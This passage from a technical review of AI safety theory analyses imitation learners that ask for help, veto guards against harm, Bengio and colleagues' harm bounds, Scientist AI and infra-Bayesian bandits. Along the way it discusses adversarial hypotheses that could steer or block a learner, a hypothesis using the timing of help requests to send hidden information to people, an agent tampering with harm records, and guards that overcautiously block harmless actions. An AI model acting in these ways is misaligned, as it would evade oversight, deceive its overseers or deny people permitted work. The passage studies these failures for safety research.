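The number of abstentions also depends on how the adversarial weight is distributed. Suppose D's prior weight of 0.09 were split evenly among a hundred hypotheses, each of which errs at a different one of the first hundred steps. With α = 0.001, each would be plausible, and the forecaster would abstain at nearly every step once N's weight had faded. If the same weight were split among ten thousand hypotheses, each erring at a different step, each would have too little weight to enter the plausible set, and the forecaster would follow H. The guard therefore causes the most abstentions when there are enough adversarial hypotheses to cover many steps and each still has enough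 weight to be plausible.

### How many requests the theory allows

The imitator learns less than the forecaster because it sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. If the demonstrator behaved as H predicts, the imitator would need 14 answers to rule out N. It would ask 14 times over about 29 steps, twice as often as the forecaster abstains.

The corresponding theorem limits the cubes of the probabilities instead of the squares. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

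expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Disagreement among plausible hypotheses produces useful data only with probability θ, which adds the extra factor of θ.

The factor α⁻³ comes from how the proof isolates a single hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues show that a mixture of the top n hypotheses has a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. They then recover the nth hypothesis's forecast by comparing the mixture of the top n with the mixture of the top n − 1. If that hypothesis holds only a fraction α of the weight, this step can multiply errors by 1/α, and so squared errors by 1/α². Adding up the squared errors of as many as 1/α hypotheses contributes the third factor of 1/α.

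Since α should be a few orders of magnitude below w, the limit effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. The error limits for an ordinary mixture grow with ln(1/w), and those for a learner that follows its most probable hypothesis grow with 1/w. The paper calls the fourth power a weakness and leaves open whether a better proof could remove it.

If the sum of cubes is finite, the expected number of requests after t steps grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3). Requests therefore become rarer over time, but they may never stop.

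### The theory beside the toy run

The travel-agent simulation shows how loose this limit can be. Each of the three clients has four features, and for each feature the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses. With equal prior weights and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the set is at most about 5 in a billion.

Most steps need no decision, because no client wants a recommendation. The imitator made 487 ± 53 requests per run, on about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 steps that needed a decision. With 17 possible actions, the theoretical limit on requests is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so a run would have to last about that many steps before the limit ruled out a request at every step.

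A rough calculation comes much closer to the observed number. A rival hypothesis leaves the set when its weight falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ of the total, a loss of 46.5 bits. If the probability of a feature is actually 1/3 but is 2/3 under the rival hypothesis, each of the demonstrator's answers shifts the odds against the rival by a third of a bit on average, so ruling it out takes about 140 answers. Covering three clients takes about 420, and somewhat more because the learner has to settle all four features for each client.

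By this reasoning, raising α to 10⁻⁷ would roughly halve the number of requests, but the chance of losing the true hypothesis could be as high as 5 per cent. The simulation is favourable to the learner, though, because its hypotheses differ in ways that show up in ordinary decisions and none of them is adversarial.

Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which many hypotheses nearly match the true one and each disagrees with it at a different step. The true hypothesis then gains only a little weight at each step. They suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, to reduce the number of later requests. This works well if many hypotheses disagree with the true one early on. In the worked example, it would eliminate N and raise H's weight from 0.01 to 0.10, but D would still outweigh H by the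 same ratio.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Matching the demonstrator's actions is useful mainly because it prevents disasters that the demonstrator would have avoided. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the learner takes any given action unaided no more often than the demonstrator would, and when it asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action. The total probability of an action is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always chose.

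The learner can take an action that the demonstrator would never take only if the true hypothesis has left the set, and the chance of this over the entire run is at most α/w. If one of the travel agency's clients always wants a Michelin star and the demonstrator always asks for one, the chance that the learner ever fails to ask for one is at most about 5 in a billion.

The result is much weaker for events that are merely rare. For an event that has a very small probability P under the demonstrator, the paper's limit on its probability under the learner is roughly

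t² × s ÷ (ln(1/P))³

where t is the number of steps and s is the limit on the sum of cubes. This goes to zero with P, but very slowly. With the toy example's numbers it drops below 1 only when P is smaller than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), and until then it says nothing.

The theorem also requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Its advantage over earlier theory is that it does not assume a limit on how bad an event can be. A bound on average loss can allow a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The theorem is instead based on the idea that if the demonstrator makes an event extremely unlikely, there may be a very good reason to avoid it.

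### Can bad luck remove the honest hypothesis?

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski calls methods of this kind the consensus algorithm. In Demski's general version, the list of hypotheses could be a Bayesian's top 100 or the results of training a neural network 100 times from different starting points. Demski accepts that if one hypothesis on the list is honest and at least as accurate as the rest, an adversarial hypothesis can only agree with it or block the output. Much of Demski's later exchange with Michael Cohen is about whether that condition can hold and how much harm blocking can do.

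Demski first worries that the learner will drop the honest hypothesis through bad luck. Suppose a learner imitates Sally, who has many small, unrelated preferences that no hypothesis predicts in full. An honest hypothesis happens to be right about flowers and an adversarial one about butter, and then butter becomes important to Sally. Suppose also that the two start with equal weights, and that the honest hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.5 to each choice Sally makes about butter, while the adversarial one assigns 0.9. With α = 0.001, the honest hypothesis drops out after 12 such choices. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, it drops out after 55. If only adversarial hypotheses remain, they can agree on a harmful action, and the learner will take it without asking.

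This can't happen often if the true hypothesis is in the prior, because the limit of α/w covers the whole run, not just a single step. Demski's example assumes that no hypothesis is completely right. Cohen replied that this lack of knowledge should affect honest and adversarial hypotheses equally. If the prior includes an adversarial hypothesis that accounts for butter, it should also include an honest one that does, and the question is again how their weights compare.

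That reply is convincing for a learner that considers every hypothesis up to some level of complexity. A practical learner generates only some of them, and Cohen conceded that it might miss the honest version and that he had no reliable way to include it. Demski added that when no hypothesis is true, the ranking can shift back and forth forever, with no limit on how far an honest hypothesis may fall. Cohen agreed that this applies when the list of hypotheses is fixed and the learner runs forever, but he expected a capable learner to form a new hypothesis that combined the information in the others. No theorem covers this case, and the paper lists realizability and the choice of α as its main weaknesses. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and the paper offers no general method for making one.

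### Can a hypothesis describe the demonstrator?

As an earlier section explained, realizability may fail when the learner is part of the world it has to predict. Cohen argued that imitation avoids the worst of this problem, because the hypotheses only have to describe a person, not the computer that runs the learner. But he did not think anyone could in practice compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain.

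Demski objected that the learner's requests affect the demonstrator, so a full description of the demonstrator's behaviour does depend on the computer. The theorem on unlikely events excludes this by assuming that the demonstrator behaves the same way whether or not the learner has been asking for help. Cohen thought the computer is rarely among the most important causes of what a demonstrator does. This seems reasonable for someone who recommends restaurants, but less so for someone who spends the day answering the learner's requests and may become bored, hurried or too trusting.

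### Who controls the timing of requests?

An adversarial hypothesis that can't control the learner's actions can still determine when the learner asks for help, because disagreement between hypotheses triggers the request. Demski considered this the most serious problem. For example, the self-driving car from the first section could be made to ask for feedback in mid-manoeuvre.

Cohen answered that the request makes no difference to the outcome, because the learner imitates what the person would do if handed control at that moment. If the person would crash, accurate hypotheses predict the crash, and the learner crashes whether it asks or not. A better design would record how people drive once they have had time to take in the situation. The system would then warn a person a few seconds before it might need an answer. This would avoid the dangerous sudden request but interrupt people more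 often, sometimes needlessly, and it works only if the learner can predict when it will be uncertain.

Demski's deeper concern was that an adversarial hypothesis could use the timing of requests to send information to people. Cohen replied that this channel is tiny, because a hypothesis that errs to force a request loses most of its weight. Picking one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, which he doubted could be dangerous. Demski preferred to assume that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel.

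The worked example supports Cohen's claim about flagrant errors, though D can still make two of them when α is 0.001 and eight when α is 10⁻¹⁴. The timing of eight requests over a million steps could convey about 144 bits.

A subtler adversary could do better if the demonstrator's behaviour is partly random. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions by tossing a coin. H gives each action 0.5, but D gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9, so the learner asks one time in ten. Each answer lowers D's log weight relative to H by about 0.02 nats on average. With its nine-to-one lead and α = 0.001, D could cause about 450 requests over some 4,500 steps before dropping out. It couldn't set the exact time of each request, but it could make requests more common at some times than at others. The theorem limits the cubes of the request probabilities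 for the same reason, since mild disagreement can produce many requests before there is enough data to detect it.

Someone also has to remain available for as long as the learner runs. Cohen thought this a small burden, because one person could serve many copies of the system. The burden can depend on the number of separate interruptions as well as the number of requests. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ryan Hoque and colleagues in which the imitator, once it has asked for help, keeps asking until its estimated error is well below the level that prompted the first request. The person answers more requests in total but is interrupted less often.

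### Asking for help without a prior

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) limits requests without weighing hypotheses by a prior, because Bayesian inference is often too hard to compute. At each step, the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows the right action. The score for a step, which the learner never sees, is the chance of avoiding an irreparable error at that step. The product of the scores is the chance of getting through the whole run safely, and regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the learner's.

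To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked the mentor about, the learner needs some connection between inputs. The assumption of *local generalization* provides one: using the action the mentor took on a nearby input reduces the chance of safety by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections and picks the safe action in each by a coin toss, so asking in one section gives no information about the others. With a million steps, 1,000 requests, 30,000 sections and L = 1, the learner has to guess in at least 97 per cent of the sections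 and is wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 120,000, but there are about 485,000 of them, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent.

The result changes if the learner knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Both the regret and the share of steps with requests then go to zero as the run gets longer, provided the class is simple by one of two standard measures. An adversary may choose the inputs freely if the class is simple by the *Littlestone dimension*, but if it is simple only by the *VC dimension*, the inputs must also not be too concentrated on a few points.

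*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to a learner that also has to earn reward, in a world where some actions can't be undone. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, with both starting from the same state. If the learner falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses at every later step adds to its regret. Many earlier definitions compare the two only from the learner's current state, so a learner already in the trap appears to do as well as possible.

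Their learner uses an ordinary prediction algorithm to propose an action. The learner then looks for the nearest earlier state in which the mentor took that action when asked. If that state is more than a distance ε from the present one, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random occasionally, to keep training the prediction algorithm.

The guarantee combines a limit on the number of mistakes with a limit on the harm from each one. If a single number describes the state and the run has a million steps, the learner asks at random about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of an irreparable error, for a total of about 0.032. Such an error could eliminate the reward for the whole run, so the regret is at most about 32,000 out of a million.

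With n numbers describing the state and T steps, both the regret and the requests grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The next table gives the resulting share of steps on which the learner asks, again without constant and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Share of steps with a request, run of a million steps | Length of run at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
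| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The requests become so frequent because the learner has to cover the whole space with states in which it has seen the mentor act. Plaut and colleagues describe their rates as "barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect the learner would make considerably fewer requests if it started with a set of recorded examples.

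The regret grows with the length of the run at the same exponent that Ortner and Ryabko obtained in 2012 for a learner that can recover from every error. Dealing with irreversible errors therefore requires the mentor's time but doesn't increase the exponent.

Both this learner and the imitator of Cohen and colleagues aim only to match their mentor, so a poor mentor limits the reward they can earn. Plaut and colleagues point to a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the learner can eventually do better than its mentor. That result requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the best one. But it also assumes finitely many hypotheses and states, and the learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of states.

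The distance rule can stop D without considering its weight. If D led the prediction algorithm to propose an action at step 101 that the mentor had never taken in a similar state, the learner would ask. If the mentor had taken the action in a similar state, local generalization would limit the harm. The protection therefore depends on measuring similarity correctly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. If step 101 looked like all the others but had far higher stakes, a familiar action could be disastrous, and the local generalization assumption would hold only with a value of L so large that the guarantee would be worthless.

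## Vetoing actions on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

A learner that chooses its own actions, rather than imitating a person, can use its plausible hypotheses to check each action for harm before taking it. Under the veto rule, the learner rejects an action if its probability of harm exceeds a threshold C under any plausible hypothesis. As long as the honest hypothesis is in the set, adding an adversarial one can't make the learner accept a harmful action. It can make the learner reject a harmless one, so the main drawback of the rule is forgone reward.

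### The pessimistic agent

An early version of the idea uses reward instead of harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that selects hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until their combined share of the total exceeds β. For each policy (a complete plan for how to act), the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses. It then follows the policy for which this minimum is highest.

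Such an agent avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posterior, then calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were true. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

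If the true hypotheses are in the agent's priors, its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a coin, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run. But the theorems don't bound how long any of this takes.

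The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and cw is the prior weight of a false hypothesis that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at c until E happens. While the false hypothesis is among those the agent considers, any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

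The false hypothesis is built like D, but here the agent depends on it for protection. Nobody has to describe E in advance, as long as E is simple enough for one of the agent's hypotheses to detect.

This protection requires extreme pessimism. If detecting E adds 20 bits to the true hypothesis, c is about one in a million. If w is 0.01, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent then requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹⁰. At that setting, any hypothesis with more than one ten-billionth of the posterior weight can lower the agent's worst case.

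The proof doesn't require E to be bad, so it also implies that a travel agent won't recommend a Thai restaurant if its mentor never has.

### Two limits on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply worst-case reasoning directly to harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. Using the committee's highest estimate of harm can't underestimate the danger, but it may greatly overestimate it.

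Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The true hypothesis then eventually has the most weight. From that point on, the learner can look for the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Call it the cautious hypothesis. By definition,

weight(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ weight(true) × harm(true)

The true hypothesis has at least as much weight as the cautious one, so the cautious one must give at least as high a probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify when this starts to hold. It also does not apply to D, because a hypothesis that changes its forecast at a chosen date does not describe independent draws.

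For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the true hypothesis's posterior weight probably never falls far below its prior weight w. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ largest value of (weight × harm) ÷ (δ × w)

With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the divisor is 0.001. Even if the true hypothesis held all the weight and gave an action a 1 per cent chance of harm, the limit would be 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

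A stronger version uses only the plausible set and drops the division. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds its highest probability under any hypothesis in the set. This limit is itself a probability, so it can't exceed 1. However, approximating the plausible set is computationally much harder than approximating the posterior.

The table compares the veto with a guard that averages the probabilities of harm by posterior weight. In the table, H is true, only H and D have any weight, α is 0.001 and C is 0.1.

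| Action | Harm under H | Harm under D | D's weight | Average | Worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05: allow | 0.5: reject |
| Dangerous | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.495: reject | 0.5: reject |
| Harmless | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.89: reject | 0.99: reject |
| Harmless | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.011: allow | 0.99: reject |

The veto is better when an adversarial hypothesis dominates the posterior and makes a dangerous action look safe, but worse when a hypothesis with very little weight makes a harmless action look dangerous.

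### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both kinds of guard on a bandit problem with ten actions, or arms. Each arm is a random string of ten 0s and 1s that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both it and an unknown string of the same length have a 1, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possibilities for the unknown string and picks arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

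If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit "explodes" and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues designed it this way to imitate a conflict between safety and a user's goal, such as profit. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guard rejects all ten arms. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guard and compared the results with those of a guard that was given the unknown string.

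Even that guard allowed many explosions when C was 0.1, though almost none when C was small enough. Individually acceptable risks add up. If 25 actions each carry a 10 per cent chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 93 per cent.

The veto's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early explosions began to reduce it. With α close to 0, the veto rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at the higher thresholds. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The guard based on independent data was about as conservative as the veto with a low α, although its assumptions do not hold in this problem.

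The first step shows why a small α is so restrictive. The limit on reward is about 4.1, so an arm with an average reward of 2 has a 1.7 per cent chance of exploding, and one with an average of 3 has a 13 per cent chance. For the guarantee to hold with a probability of 90 per cent, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. All 1,024 strings are then plausible at the start, including the string of ten 1s, which gives every arm its highest possible average. The table shows what each guard allows at C = 0.1.

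| Guard | Arms allowed at the first step | Share of arms | Chance that it rejects all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the unknown string | True average of at most 2 | 53% | 3% |
| Averages over the posterior | At most four 1s | 38% | 1% |
| Veto with α just under 0.0001 | At most two 1s | 5% | 57% |

With the veto, more than half of the episodes end before the agent acts. In the others, it can begin only with arms that have at most two 1s, whose rewards give no information about the remaining positions. The string of ten 1s is improbable and untested, but it is not adversarial.

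A larger α would avoid this, but the guarantee no longer holds once α exceeds 1/1,024. In a separate test without rejections or explosions, the worst plausible case overestimated the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of the overestimates were for safer actions, and for actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5, a large α usually led to underestimates.

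### Why false alarms persist

A learner can't correct a wrong prediction about an action it never takes. A hypothesis that causes a false alarm therefore stays in the plausible set and can block the action again. With α = 0.001, the set can have up to a thousand members, each of which may block different actions.

An adversarial hypothesis could exploit the veto by blocking every action except one. The honest hypothesis would also have to allow that action, so the adversary could only steer the learner among actions that are safe enough. The adversary could also block every action, which only ends the episode in the bandit problem but may cause an autopilot to crash.

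The same persistence is useful when the danger is real but untested. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one about actual harm and one about recorded harm. The two hypotheses make the same predictions while the recording works, so data can't separate them. If the actual-harm hypothesis also treats tampering with the records as harm, a veto with a small enough α will probably block the first attempt to tamper. An averaging guard with C = 0.1 could allow that attempt if the recorded-harm hypothesis had 95 per cent of the weight.

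Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. However much data the learner has, some simple hypotheses that fit all of it may still predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody has bounded the reward lost by vetoing those actions.

Any guard that blocks every dangerous program must also block some harmless ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. The proof doesn't show how many harmless programs a safe guard must block, and it covers arbitrary programs, which may be much harder to judge than the actions of a particular system.

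Measuring false alarms is also difficult. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives the exact trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers when a guard's decisions do not affect what the agent proposes next. In that case, a guard can be certified as safe from a limited sample, but it may have to block everything to qualify. When the agent responds to being blocked, records of its unguarded behaviour may not reveal the trade-off at all.

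### What a mentor can unblock

Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Suppose D has 1 per cent of the weight and gives a harmless action a 0.99 chance of causing harm. If the mentor takes the action and nothing bad happens, D's weight falls to about 0.0001, which is below α, so D leaves the plausible set and the action is available again. If D began with 90 per cent of the weight, two demonstrations would be enough to remove it.

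This works only if harm would be visible soon after the action. A demonstration today is not evidence against a hypothesis that predicts harm ten years later. The mentor also has to take the blocked action, or one similar enough to test the same hypothesis. Otherwise, the action may stay blocked forever.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem on matching the mentor's reward implies that overcaution is limited in the long run, since an agent that rejected too many actions would earn less than its mentor. But the theorem applies to an agent that hands over control whenever the mentor seems likely to do much better. Bengio and colleagues' guard only rejects actions, and they do not prove a similar result for it.

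A developer could also replace the veto with a penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an agent has a safe default action and subtracts λ times an overseer's warning signal from the usefulness of each alternative. Suppose every harmful action produces a signal of at least κ, the default produces none, and no action's usefulness exceeds the default's by more than B. Setting λ = B/κ then rules out every harmful action. If the overseer's signals for harmful actions are half as strong, λ has to double, and so does the penalty on any harmless action that triggers a false warning. A better overseer therefore reduces the reward lost to caution, whereas the veto rejects an action however useful it is.

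### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the paper on harm bounds, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* Its main project is Scientist AI, a system trained to predict and explain the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using it as a guard that estimates how likely another system's actions are to cause harm and rejects the risky ones. LawZero's immediate goal is a guard that developers can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

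*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a formal safety case for a system built around a Predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

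This guard uses the Predictor's own estimate rather than the worst plausible hypothesis. It is therefore closer to averaging, so one odd hypothesis is less likely to block an answer, but the guard protects less if an adversarial hypothesis dominates. Using log-odds restores some of the veto's caution when harm is otherwise very unlikely. If a hypothesis with 1 per cent of the weight raises the estimate from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, the log-odds rise by 4.6, compared with 3.7 for a rise from 1 to 30 per cent.

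The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded answers raise the log-odds of harm by more than an allowed amount. It groups possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. The chance is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, multiplied by the most that training can increase such a share. Neither factor can be calculated directly in practice, but according to the safety case both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward. In one illustration, harm requires a guard to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of all of them would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single adversarial hypothesis could produce all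 the errors together.

For a learner whose prior contains D, the more serious limitation is that the theorem measures harm by the same posterior that the Predictor is trained to match. If D held 90% of that posterior and made a dangerous answer look safe, a perfectly trained Predictor would reproduce the mistake, and the answer would not count as dangerous under the theorem. The safety case leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. It also suggests a prior that favours short descriptions, the kind that Christiano's argument targets.

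LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes from the safety case that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This claim is about how training shapes the Predictor and doesn't cover the usefulness lost when the guard withholds answers. Withholding is the safe default in the theorem, so a system that never answered would pass the theorem's test.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different objection, which is that if a guard has to be as capable as the system it checks, it probably needs about as much computing power, and it is then unclear why anyone would run the untrusted system. The untrusted system might still be useful if it is better at proposing actions, but the developer would have to pay to run both.

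No published test shows how often a Scientist AI guard would block harmless actions. The safety case leaves empirical testing to future work, and none of the three papers on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 tests a guard. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

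## Hypotheses that specify the world only in part

The guarantees for the veto and for the learner that asks for help require the true hypothesis to be on the learner's list. It usually won't be, because a complete description of the physical world would be far too large for any learner to use. Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have worked on a theory in which a hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) introduces the general theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, as a change to Bayesian decision theory for cases where the environment may lie outside everything the learner can consider.

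### Limits in place of forecasts

An ordinary hypothesis gives a single probability distribution for what follows an action. Kosoy's hypotheses instead give a *credal set*, a closed convex set of distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates credal sets with an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Suppose someone thinks only that the probability of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that pays $100 on red is then worth at least $40 on average, and so is the same bet on black. Someone who values bets by this minimum would pay at most $40 for either, although one of the two must win. Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour raises the minimum to $50, but not if someone could change the balls after seeing the toss.

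Kosoy's learning problem, the *robust bandit*, has an opponent who moves second in this way. In each of T rounds:

1. The learner picks an action.
2. The opponent sees the action and picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives for it.
3. Nature draws an outcome from that distribution. The learner sees the outcome and receives a reward, which is a known function of the action and the outcome.

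The opponent can change its choice every round based on the whole history. Kosoy regards it as a metaphor for whatever is too hard to model, not as an actual agent.

An action's guaranteed reward under a hypothesis is its lowest expected reward over the credal set. Let V* be the highest guaranteed reward of any action under the true hypothesis. The regret, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define it, is

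T × V* − the learner's expected total reward

The comparator is therefore someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the opponent will do, and who applies the minimax rule only to the part of the world that the hypothesis leaves open.

Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and considers two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Average reward of A | Average reward of B | Best guaranteed reward |
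|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5, from A |
| Narrow | 0.5 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8, from B |

If Wide is true and the opponent always holds B to 0.3, a learner that always picks B has a regret of 200 over 1,000 rounds, while one that always picks A has none.

### What still has to be true

B's average reward might be 0.9 on some days and 0.3 on others, depending on the weather or on what the learner did last week. A hypothesis that gave B a fixed average of 0.6 would then be false, but Wide would be true as long as B's average stayed within Wide's limits in every round. Several hypotheses can also be true at once. If B always averages 0.85, both Wide and Narrow are true.

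Kosoy's example of a practical use is a learner that sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The total number of leisure trips has a constant average, which the learner has to learn. How the trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The learner's hypotheses leave this split unspecified, whereas an ordinary hypothesis would have to predict it.

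The theory also helps when the world contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. To do well against every strategy in the class, Bob may need one from outside it, which would make Alice's assumption false. A hypothesis that only limits what Bob might do can still be true.

But a hypothesis whose limits are wide enough to make it certainly true may be useless. If the limits for both actions ran from 0 to 1, the guaranteed reward would be 0, so no learner could have positive regret.

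### Reward that the regret does not count

Kosoy calls this weaker notion of regret "the price we have to pay". Suppose that Wide is the only hypothesis and that the world always gives 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. A learner that always picks A earns 500 in 1,000 rounds and has zero regret, although always picking B would have earned 900. No bound on regret would rule out this shortfall of 400 units of reward.

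With only two actions, the learner could avoid most of this loss by using a method for *adversarial bandits*, which needs no hypotheses. These methods measure regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, which here earns 0.9 per round. But their regret grows like √(number of actions × number of rounds), so with a million actions the bound is uninformative for about the first million rounds. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of tasks with several steps in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. They use the lower benchmark to avoid this.

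Appel and Kosoy also note that the loss can be smaller than it looks. If a learner has low regret under every hypothesis on its list, its average reward must be close to or above the best guarantee of any listed hypothesis that is consistent with the world. Suppose the list includes both Narrow and Wide, and the learner's regret is at most 30 under either. In the world where B always yields 0.9, Narrow is also true, so the learner's total reward must be at least 800 − 30 = 770. It therefore forgoes at most 130 instead of 400.

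This requires the list to include a hypothesis like Narrow. If B is better only on days that follow a pattern, and no hypothesis on the list describes that pattern, the learner may never benefit from it.

### How quickly the learner learns

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic. Among the hypotheses that the data have not yet ruled out, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best action under it until it has learned enough to rule out more hypotheses.

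In the example, an optimistic learner starts with Narrow and picks B. If B yields 0.8 or more, the learner has no reason to change. If B yields only 0.3, the learner can be fairly sure after about 50 rounds that Narrow is false. It then switches to A, having lost about 10 units relative to picking A from the start.

For hypotheses that limit outcomes by linear equations, Kosoy proves that regret over T rounds grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring these factors and constants, regret is 1 per cent of the number of rounds when T is 10,000 and 0.1 per cent when T is a million. Regret grows at the same rate in ordinary linear bandits, where each action's expected reward is a linear function of its features. These bandits are a special case of Kosoy's problem, so no learner can improve on √T in general. Leaving part of the world unspecified therefore makes the constants larger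 but doesn't make regret grow faster with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

One of these constants depends on an angle. A hypothesis's equations define a flat surface, and it allows the outcomes on that surface that are also in the set of possible outcomes. If the surface meets the edge of that set at a small angle, a tiny error in the equations can greatly change which outcomes the hypothesis allows. Kosoy's upper bound on regret is inversely proportional to a generalised sine of this angle.

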